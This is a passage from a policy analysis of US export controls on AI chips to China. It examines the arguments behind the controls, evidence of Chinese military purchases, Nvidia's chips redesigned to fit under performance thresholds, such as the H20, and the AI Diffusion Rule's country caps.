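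Even an honest buyer may not be free to keep its promise. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company in Shanghai has no independent court where it can challenge an order from the security services. This part of the argument has the least public evidence behind it, because the procurement records mostly show the armed forces paying for what they want. WireScreen found that the military's logistics force had awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for GPU time from Paratera, a listed company that rents out computing. Under such a contract, military work runs on chips that stay in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. BIS addressed rental through data centres in a further rule in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final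 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes.

The diversion argument depends on the limits of what the exporting state can find out. It would be much weaker if inspectors could watch how a buyer used its chips, or if the chips could reliably report their use. It is also weaker for a buyer in a country that admits inspectors and whose courts enforce companies' contracts.

### The total-capacity argument

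According to the total-capacity argument, officials should refuse the sale even if they have verified that the buyer will use the chips only for civilian work, because civilian use still makes a rival country better at AI.

The premise comes from a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave to a technology summit three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), Sullivan said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips.

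Sullivan did not mention buyers' promises, but his argument implies that they don't matter. Under a sliding scale, the government allows a sale once the product is old enough. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, any sale that helps the other side catch up works against that aim, whatever the buyer does with the product. Sullivan also praised the restrictions on Russia for showing that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" as well as prevent particular harms.

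BIS did not openly adopt this reasoning. It wrote about limiting China's AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary" to American interests, which is closer to the diversion argument. But in practice, a presumption of denial for every buyer in China serves either purpose.

The total-capacity argument also has a military version, and there is now some evidence for it. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. In these documents, military units asked for systems built on commercial language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Another wanted one to coordinate a group of unmanned vehicles,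 and a third planned a training range for cyber attacks.

DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. If it had promised to use them only for a commercial language model, it would have kept that promise, and China's military would still have benefited. End-use checks could not have prevented this, because DeepSeek would have been using the chips as declared. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's leading AI companies will also slow its military.

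The argument is weaker for the hospital. A model that reads X-rays adds little to China's lead in any field that worries the Pentagon. A supporter can answer that every chip the hospital imports frees another for an AI company, but this is true only while chips are scarce and the two buyers would otherwise compete for the same ones.

The two arguments also give reason to worry about different sales. If a weapons laboratory obtains 16 powerful chips, that is a serious failure under the diversion argument but a trivial one under the total-capacity argument. The reverse is true if a commercial laboratory with an honest business plan obtains 100,000.

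### A simple model of the licensing decision

A small model makes it easier to see what an official would need to know to judge sales one at a time. Let B be the civil benefit of a sale, p the chance that the buyer misuses the chips without detection, and H the harm if that happens. If only misuse does harm, the official should approve the sale when

B > p × H

Suppose an order brings a benefit of $10 million. The table shows the expected harm, p × H, for three chances of misuse (p) and three sizes of harm (H). All the figures are invented.

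| Chance of undetected misuse | Harm of $40 million | Harm of $400 million | Harm of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 million: approve | $4 million: approve | $40 million: refuse |
| 5% | $2 million: approve | $20 million: refuse | $200 million: refuse |
| 20% | $8 million: approve | $80 million: refuse | $800 million: refuse |

The decision here depends mostly on the estimate of harm. If misuse would cost $40 million, the official approves the order at any of the three chances of misuse, and if it would cost $4 billion, the official refuses it at any of them. The chance of misuse changes the decision only in the middle column. Doubling either estimate doubles the expected harm, but the estimate of harm matters more because it is less certain. Its invented range covers a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 20 for the chance of misuse, and a real official would struggle to narrow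 it. Nobody has published a good estimate of what a few hundred more chips contribute to a weapon.

A buyer's promise affects only the chance of misuse, and only slightly, because most dishonest buyers will make it too. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants intend misuse, and nine in ten of them sign the same certificate that every honest applicant signs. About 4.5 per cent of the buyers who sign would still intend misuse. An inspection system that caught four in five cases in time would cut the chance of undetected misuse from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which would change the refusal in the middle of the table to an approval. However, the record of inspections in China in the 1990s is discouraging.

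To represent the total-capacity argument, the model needs one more term: C, the harm that an honest buyer does simply by adding to the rival's AI capability. The official should then approve only if

B > p × H + (1 − p) × C

If C is $15 million, the official refuses the $10 million sale even when p is zero. As long as misuse is at least as harmful as honest use, a higher p doesn't change that decision, so the official has no reason to ask about the buyer's intentions. The decision then depends on C, which depends on what the buyer would do without the sale. If the buyer could get a Chinese chip nearly as good, the sale adds little to China's capability and C is small. H is small too, because a military buyer with a good substitute gains little from misuse.

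The model treats each order separately, but the combined harm from many orders may be greater than the sum of their individual harms. A hundred buyers who each look harmless may together supply enough chips for a large training run.

### Rules and standards

An official who applied the model to each order would be using what lawyers call a standard. The October 2022 threshold is closer to a rule, in which officials estimate a chip's danger once, from its performance, and apply the result to every buyer in the country.

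In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal economist Louis Kaplow compared two ways of writing a law. A rule settles beforehand what is allowed, as when a law forbids driving faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard leaves part of that question to whoever judges the case later, as when a law forbids driving at an excessive speed. Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write, because someone has to gather information and draw the line in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply, because drivers and courts must work out each time what it means. The extra work of writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when similar cases come up often.

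A performance rule suits AI chips fairly well. Manufacturers sell thousands of identical chips, and sellers can find the relevant specifications in a brochure. Reviewing 1,600 applications a year individually would mean investigating many Chinese companies that American officials cannot visit. A rule also lets a seller know before it designs a chip whether it will need a licence.

The usual objection to rules is that they prohibit some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. The 2022 threshold blocked the sale of an A100 to a hospital, but it let a laboratory buy a chip with the same computing power and slower links to other chips, or a large number of weaker chips. Manufacturers can also design a chip to fall just below a precise limit, which they couldn't do with a standard like "too useful to an army".

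Kaplow thought this complaint was often misdirected, because simple laws fit badly whether they are rules or standards, and a detailed enough rule can fit as closely as an official's judgement. But detail can also make a rule hard to understand. In its October 2023 reply to comments on the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) summarised a complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand the text, and that other firms would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified the calculation for 3A090 anyway.

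Speed also mattered. Some companies had asked for more time to prepare, but BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Officials can publish a numerical limit and apply it within days, while investigating the buyers would have taken much longer.

### Evidence of Chinese military use

Nvidia has argued that the danger of diversion to military use is largely imaginary. McFaul and Bresnick report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the Chinese military does not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. If so, the threshold blocks a great deal of civilian trade to prevent diversion that rarely happens.

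The procurement records show that Chinese military units want the chips. WireScreen found more than 540 records that named a particular model. The A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, and requests continued after each round of controls. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 linked computers. The National University of Defense Technology awarded it to Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Tom's Hardware noted in *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* that Chinese law did not forbid any of these purchases, which helps explain why the buyers advertised them openly.

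Some of the requests stated a purpose. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), a military cyber unit in Beijing asked in January 2024 for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. McFaul and Bresnick found that a military research laboratory wanted 16 H100s in May 2025 to help model electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

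But these records mainly show demand. The New York Times points out that they show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, not the chips arriving. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the newspaper that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Contract awards cannot prove that, although it would be strange if so many suppliers had won orders over six years and delivered nothing. McFaul and Bresnick write more cautiously that they cannot judge the scale of use from public documents. The records may also miss secret purchases, so the true scale could be higher or lower than the published tenders suggest.

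John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military had requested. He said China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces, and that the idea that they relied on a small number of Nvidia's was "silly". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the army is training its own leading models on American hardware, but it is weaker against the diversion argument, because cracking passwords and modelling infrared signatures do not take 100,000 chips.

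Rizzo's point about domestic chips has become more plausible. CSET found no contract for a Chinese-designed AI chip among the 2020 purchases. Many of the recent documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed required domestic technology, and military buyers now also ask for Huawei's chips by name. However, WireScreen found units ordering servers of an approved Chinese brand with Nvidia chips inside.

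The same evidence casts doubt on how much the threshold achieves. Costello told The New York Times that the controls "introduced a lot of friction." Some tenders failed, some buyers lowered their requirements, and the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a leading military computing centre, had to advertise some orders again. But the military needed only about a year to adapt. A ban that ignores stated purposes removes the easiest method of evasion, lying to an honest seller, but it does not stop dishonest sellers, and smuggled chips have reached China in large numbers.

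### Harmless buyers and the charge of economic warfare

No one disputes that the controls hurt harmless buyers. Hospitals, universities and ordinary companies in China cannot count on buying chips that their competitors elsewhere can buy, and American sellers lose those sales. In the comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about disadvantaging American companies and that it intended the controls to be as focused as possible.

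Chinese contracts suggest that exempting universities, which seem like safe buyers, would attract the buyers the rule is meant to exclude. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for about $1.7 million, in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. They used their academic status to justify the imports and hid their links to military and intelligence bodies. The chips were often part of large orders with many other products, which made them harder for American regulators to notice. Fifty-six chips are too few to support a conclusion about Chinese universities in general, most of which may have no such links.

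Chinese critics object more to the aim than to the mistakes. In October 2022, the China Semiconductor Industry Association protested that the unilateral measures would damage the global supply chain and trust between companies. That December, the Chinese government began a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States replied that the WTO could not review national security decisions. After the WireScreen report, the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The New York Times that China opposed turning technological and economic issues into weapons. Lamb (2022), a commentator writing for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, responded to Sullivan's speech by calling the American strategy a product of a "Cold War mentality".

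American supporters of the controls deny that China has a separate civilian economy to spare. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs pass directly to the security services. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, told *The New York Times* that the controls were needed to protect America's advantage in AI and to "make sure we are not arming China".

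Sullivan's claim is too strong. If the civilian and military realms were really one, Chinese military buyers would not need shell companies and rebranded servers to get chips from civilian suppliers, although some of that disguise is meant to deceive Americans. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the boundary exists but officials in Washington cannot see where it is or rely on it to hold.

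The strength of the Chinese objection depends on which argument the policy rests on. If it rests on the diversion argument, the loss to a Chinese hospital is a side effect, and the United States should welcome any inspection method that would make the sale safe. If it rests on the total-capacity argument, holding back civilian AI in China is part of the purpose, and the critics have described the policy correctly. Its supporters then have to show that the controls widen the American lead and that the wider lead is worth the lost trade and the hostility. Huang disputes that the controls widen the lead, and says that shutting Nvidia out gives the Chinese market to its Chinese rivals.

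## The A800, H800 and H20: chips designed to fit under the limit

Nvidia kept selling AI chips in China after the October 2022 rule took effect by redesigning them to score just below the rule's performance limit. It did this with the A800 and H800, and again with the H20 after BIS changed the limits. A company can openly comply with a performance threshold in this way, whereas to evade an end-use control it has to hide what its customer is doing.

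### Slower links, same computing power

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, one on computing power and one on transfer rate, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever mattered less to its customers. It kept the computing power the same and slowed the links between chips.

The A800 replaced the A100 in China from November 2022 and exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Data Center Dynamics reported that its transfer rate was about half the H100's and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia was expecting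 $400 million of sales in China in the quarter that included August 2022, and the first restrictions put those sales at risk.

Apart from the links, the Chinese versions lost little. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon as basically identical to that of the originals. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for physical simulations, but AI developers train models mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992. The H800's was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

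BIS had limited the links between chips because training depends on them, but slower links lengthen only part of the work. Suppose eight A100s in a server spend 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging results (both figures are invented). On A800s the exchange takes one and a half times as long, so the step takes 110 milliseconds instead of 100. A buyer can make up for that with about 10 per cent more chips or time.

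The real loss can be smaller, because a chip can send one set of results while it calculates the next. A large training run also spreads over many servers, and the network between servers is usually much slower than the links inside them, so engineers already arranged the work to send little data between servers. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and adapted its software to the H800's slower links. Nvidia gave it extensive technical help, according to a congressman's letter that MeriTalk describes.

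BIS concluded in October 2023 that chips its limits did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". By then the A800 had been on sale for almost a year and the H800 for nearly seven months.

### The October 2023 repair

BIS first dropped the transfer-rate condition. The control then covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, however slow its links were.

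The threshold still allowed sales of a chip with a TPP of 4,700, or of weaker chips in larger numbers. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower it to 1,600, but that figure alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that they did not want to control. BIS needed a way to distinguish a small modern chip from a large old one with the same computing power.

It chose performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The calculation counts only silicon made with the newer kinds of transistor, in general use since about the 16-nanometre generation, and leaves out separate stacks of memory. For the A100 the sum is:

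4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04

BIS now places a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more in the upper band if its density is at least 5.92. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) point out in *All In*, a note for the consultancy Rhodium Group, that this new density limit is just below the A100's figure.

If a manufacturer divided the A100's design into three, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664 on about 275 square millimetres of silicon. The computing power and the area would both fall by two-thirds, so the density would still be 6.04, and each piece would need a licence, as the A100 does. Under the 2022 rule, none of the three would have needed one. The density test also covers Google's TPU v4, whose TPP of 4,400 is below 4,800 but whose density is 7.81. It does not cover Nvidia's older V100, which has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.45.

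The revised rule still does not cover less powerful chips. If the manufacturer divides the A100 into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,248 and needs no licence under this entry. The pieces must stay on separate circuit boards because the rule adds together all the chips on one board. A buyer then has to connect four times as many parts to get the same computing power, which is inconvenient, costs more money and uses more electricity, but is possible.

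Last, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a lower band for data-centre chips that it considered less dangerous but still useful to a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" training large AI systems. Exporters can sell these chips to China under the notification procedure. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* reports that officials told reporters these were "gray-zone" chips and that the upper band's two tests together set "a bright line restriction".

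Goujon and Kleinhans read the whole package as a warning to chip designers against making high-performance products for China, since the rules would eventually cover those products too. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, had been considering Chinese versions of two of its chips, and Goujon and Kleinhans judged that the new rule had ended those plans. Nvidia still went ahead with chips for China, and within about three weeks of the rule's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis was describing a new set that included the H20.

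### The H20 against each limit

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both give the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's silicon with many of the computing units switched off. Goujon and Kleinhans's figures for the H100 imply a die of about 814 square millimetres. Switched-off silicon still counts as area, so the H20's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

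| Test for data-centre chips | Band | Result for the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Upper | TPP too low |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Upper | TPP high enough, density too low |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Lower | Density in range, TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Lower | TPP high enough, density too low |

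The H20 therefore escaped even the notification requirement. It was under the third test's limit by a little over 1 per cent, almost certainly by design.

Unlike the A800, the H20 gave up a significant amount of computing performance. It has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 on paper. For training, the 2023 limits did what BIS wanted. Even the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that campaigned to stop H20 sales, accepts that the chip is not particularly fast for training.

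### Why the H20 was good at inference

The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 and can read it faster. It has 96 gigabytes, which it reads at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads them at about 3,350. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory capacity or bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters a great deal when a model generates text. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, is answering a single user. For each word or part of a word it generates, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes of parameters and performs roughly 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. On the H20, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic less than half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic several times faster but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the parameters, so it spends nearly all its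 time reading memory. The H20 is therefore about 19 per cent faster at this task, with less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

This simple calculation agrees with the figure that made the H20 controversial. The Institute for Progress, relying on SemiAnalysis, estimated that it was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. But the advantage depends on the kind of inference. A chip serving many users at once reads the parameters once for the whole group, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In the example above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous users. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip also has to read stored data for each one. When a model processes a long document before writing anything, arithmetic is usually the limit and the H100 is much faster.

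The 2023 rule no longer limited transfer rates between chips, so Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second. Fast links help when a model is too large for one chip and several have to share the work on every piece of text. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that chips working together this way must coordinate within about a millionth of a second to avoid wasting their memory bandwidth.

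A limit on arithmetic alone lets any chip designer, not just Nvidia, make compliant chips that still run language models quickly. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched systematically for designs that would comply with the limits. The best designs they found were 4 per cent faster than a restricted chip at taking in a prompt and 27 per cent faster at generating text.

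When BIS wrote the rule, inference was mostly used to serve customers. By early 2025 it was also an important part of training, and newer models gave better answers when they generated more text before replying. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that the restrictions did not effectively limit China's access to hardware for these uses.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. In an analysis published on 15 April 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that these orders would more than double the number of H20s in China. It also argued that every H20 took up factory capacity that Nvidia could have used to make better chips for American buyers, since Nvidia could sell everything it produced.

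The institute wanted a new control on inference chips, but it also thought the orders probably broke the existing end-use rule on supercomputers. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place exceed the limit, so the three companies would have had to spread their chips over about 500 clusters to stay legal. This calculation used the H20's speed in a shortened format that Nvidia offers in place of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Correcting it to use the ordinary 32-bit speed raises the limit to about 4,500 chips per cluster. The buyers would still have needed almost 300 clusters, so there is still reason to suspect a violation.

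The evidence of past breaches is weaker. Tencent mentioned H20s in its published code for the Hunyuan-Large model, and the institute estimated that training the model on a legal cluster would have taken four to nine months. But the instructions in that code covered only fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training.

The government had already acted when the analysis appeared. NVIDIA disclosed in a stock-exchange filing that officials had told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement also applied to other embargoed countries and to companies headquartered there. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

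The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Although this was a concern about end use, the government restricted the chip for every buyer in China rather than asking Nvidia to find out which ones were building supercomputers. For the first time, the test included the H20's strongest feature. The government imposed the new restriction through direct instructions to Nvidia and left the published limits in 3A090 unchanged, so the H20 still complied with them.

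Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and supplier orders (NVIDIA, 2025). The chip had brought in $4.6 billion that quarter, about a tenth of the company's revenue. A competitor could have told from the 2023 limits whether its own chips complied, but Nvidia lost the H20 even though it had met those limits, by a margin of a little over 1 per cent.

### The reversal and the 15 per cent deal

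In July 2025 Nvidia announced it was applying for licences to sell the H20 again and that the Trump administration had assured it of approval. The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs* reports two explanations from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said that the decision was part of a wider deal with China over rare earths, the metals manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

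Neither explanation addressed the concern about supercomputers that the US government had cited in April. Three months later, the chip and its likely buyers were the same, but the government's priorities had changed. A fixed performance threshold means officials don't have to judge each buyer, but they can still give up the whole restriction in exchange for something else they want.

The following month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in return for the licences. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later in August that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

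On a $12,000 chip the government's share would be $1,800. This raises the benefit of a sale to the United States, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the buyer misuses the chip, or the harm if it does. If the danger justified the April restriction, it is hard to see why $1,800 should compensate for it. If the danger was small, the government had no security reason to block the sale. Defenders could say that the danger was in between and that the payment made the sale worthwhile, but the administration published no estimate that would let anyone check. Little money changed hands in the end. The Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

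### Gaming cards and general-purpose processors

The H20 was within the limits, but some products that BIS was less worried about exceeded them. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, which is higher than the A100's, but it is awkward for training large models because it has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links of data-centre chips.

BIS had created the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres so that the limits would not cover more and more ordinary products over time. But the exclusion applies only to chips with a TPP below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was already above that when the rule was made. Nvidia therefore had to notify BIS before shipping the card to China. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090D, which has fewer working cores and a TPP just under 4,800.

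Marketing is also a weak test of whether a chip will be used for games or AI, because a buyer can put a card sold for gaming in a server. Ning and Wentzlaff propose defining gaming chips by their internal design instead. A government could, for instance, exempt designs that draw images well but are inherently poor at running AI models. This would allow the sale of more harmless products without relying on the maker's account of its customers, although someone would have to keep the definition up to date.

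General-purpose processors, or CPUs, run the operating system and ordinary programs on almost every computer. Designers have begun adding circuits to them that multiply grids of numbers, so that a company can run an AI model without buying a separate GPU. These circuits have pushed some CPUs over the limits. In a later study, CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found 17 CPUs that the rules appeared to cover. Thirteen were Intel Xeon data-centre processors, which may need the notification procedure. The other four, Tesla's D1 and three processors from the American start-up Tachyum, may need a full licence.

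CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs, because an older, broader entry names them and this one does not. The D1 is a doubtful example of unintended control because Tesla designed it to train AI models, and the Xeons are a better example. Seventeen products out of 900 is not many, but CSET expected the number to grow as ordinary processors improved, much as office PCs came to reach the supercomputer limits of the 1990s.

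One argument for keeping CPUs under the control is that Chinese companies could use them for inference and save their scarce GPUs for training. But CSET expected Intel and AMD to make Chinese versions quickly by disabling the extra circuits, and worried that nervous customers would switch to Chinese CPUs anyway. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China. The controls were also difficult to apply to CPUs, because their makers seldom publish the operations count that TPP requires. For example, a seller has to choose between a processor's normal clock speed and its faster short-term speed.

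### Which quantity to measure

Nvidia could slow the A800's chip-to-chip links and reduce the H20's processing power because A800 customers, and H20 customers who wanted inference, did not need all of the performance it removed. A limit restricts a use only if a designer cannot comply without making the chip much worse for that use. By this standard, total processing performance (TPP) is a reasonable measure for restricting training, and memory bandwidth is a better one for restricting text generation.

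The Institute for Progress suggested two ways for BIS to close the gap. BIS could add memory bandwidth to the existing measures, or it could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most AI chips, if the memory would need a licence on its own. BIS had restricted separate sales of such memory in December 2024, but not memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese internet company could therefore buy an H20 with the memory inside, even though a Chinese chipmaker could not freely buy the memory for its own product. The institute preferred a bandwidth limit if BIS wanted a measure it could adjust easily, and the packaging test if BIS wanted to reuse definitions exporters already knew.

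A rule that uses more measures can match chips' actual performance more closely. Ning and Wentzlaff found that combining TPP with details of a chip's design made the range of actual performance among chips with similar scores up to 42 times narrower. But fewer people would be able to follow such a rule, and exporters had already complained about the complexity of the first one.

How a rule combines its measures also matters. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions, so Nvidia could choose which one to avoid. If a rule restricts any chip that exceeds even one limit, the designer has to stay under all of them, but a gaming card or CPU that is strong in a single respect is more likely to need a licence. BIS has since used a memory limit, but only to decide which licence applications get case-by-case review. The published test for whether a chip needs a licence still does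 not include memory bandwidth.

### How often to update the limit

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in October 2023 that the government would update the rules "at least annually". Nvidia's record supports frequent updates, since each redesign took months at most and stayed on sale until officials reacted. The Institute for Progress complained that AI engineers had seen the importance of chips like the H20 almost a year before the government did, and it wanted a permanent technical team to give earlier warning. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) recommended that officials follow the papers and code that Chinese laboratories publish, which can show what chips the laboratories use and how much performance their software gets out of them.

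Frequent changes also cause problems. A company designs a chip long before selling it, so a change to the limit in between can lead to losses like the $4.5 billion charge. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned in 2023 that overly broad controls imposed without allies could "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". Buyers who expect a tighter limit next year also have reason to order early. News of the controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before they took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress. A government that updates its rules every year must be able to do so quickly and in secret, which makes it hard to consult the people who understand the products.

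### Fixed and moving limits

If a government leaves its limit unchanged, the gap between permitted chips and the best ones widens as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, a limit set at the speed of today's best chip would in five years allow about an eleventh of the speed of the best chip available then.

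They put the gap in 2025 at 23.6 times, comparing the H20's TPP with that of Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip on sale in the United States. The decision to allow sales of the H200 cut it to 3.54 times. TPP measures only arithmetic performance, so these figures leave out memory bandwidth, where the B300 is only about twice as fast as the H20. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic performance, doubling roughly every 3.3 years, so a fixed limit on it would go out of date more slowly.

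For someone who accepts the total-capacity argument, the policy is meant to widen the gap. A fixed limit is also easier for companies to plan around. But it becomes less useful as Chinese chips improve. Once Chinese factories can supply large numbers of chips that exceed the limit, blocking the sale of an equivalent American chip denies China very little, and the American company still loses the customer. The limit also covers more ordinary processors over time.

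A government could instead raise the limit as the best American chips improve, so that China can always buy chips a few generations old. Lutnick's remark about the "fourth best" chip follows this logic. This policy keeps American companies in the Chinese market, but the permitted chips improve every year. It amounts to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

Representative John Moolenaar objected that Lutnick should have compared the H20 with the chips China could mass-produce itself. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), he proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would allow sales of chips only slightly better than China's best mass-produced ones. Chinese companies would then have a reason to keep buying American hardware, which would take sales from Chinese chipmakers, and each American chip would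 add little to what China could do without it.

Tying the limit to what China can produce at scale is probably the best answer to the complaint that controls hand the market to Huawei, but it loses much of a threshold's simplicity. Officials can read the H20's TPP in Nvidia's specifications, but to measure Chinese production they would need good intelligence about factory output and the share of chips that work. Chinese companies would have reasons to overstate or understate these figures. American chipmakers would also have to design for a limit that depended on a competitor's progress.

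Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 per cent of America's. A limit on the performance of each chip cannot do that, because a buyer can always order more chips, so the government would have to count them.

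## The AI Diffusion Rule: limiting quantities and trusting approved buyers

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have restricted chip exports by quantity as well as performance, limiting how much computing power most countries could import. Data-centre operators could have bought more if they accepted security checks. BIS abandoned the rule two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody knows how well the limits would have worked.

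### Why BIS wanted to count chips

A performance threshold for each chip does not limit the total number sold. Before the rule, a seller needed no licence to send H100s to Malaysia, whether the order was for ten chips or 100,000, as long as the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country.

Some of those chips might go on to China. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as an attempt to restrict China's access to chips and computing power through third countries, including through cloud services. A cap limits how many chips can reach China through any one country, though it does not stop smuggling.

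The Biden administration was also worried about data centres that broke no law. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and should keep "frontier training at home". If American companies built their largest data centres abroad, a foreign government could seize the chips, or spies could steal the models. This resembles the total-capacity argument but applies to countries that are not rivals.

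### Three groups of countries

BIS (2025) required a licence to send upper-tier chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The first group of countries was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked for use within the group after signing a one-time certificate. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and countries under an arms embargo.

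Every other country was in the middle group, which included Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS set a national cap for each. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them after that.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Otherwise a company could have trained a model in Texas and sent the weights to a country that was not allowed the chips to train it.

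### Converting a national cap into chips

The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so in H100s the cap was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

If a country's government gave the United States assurances about export controls and security, BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent, to about 100,000 H100s.

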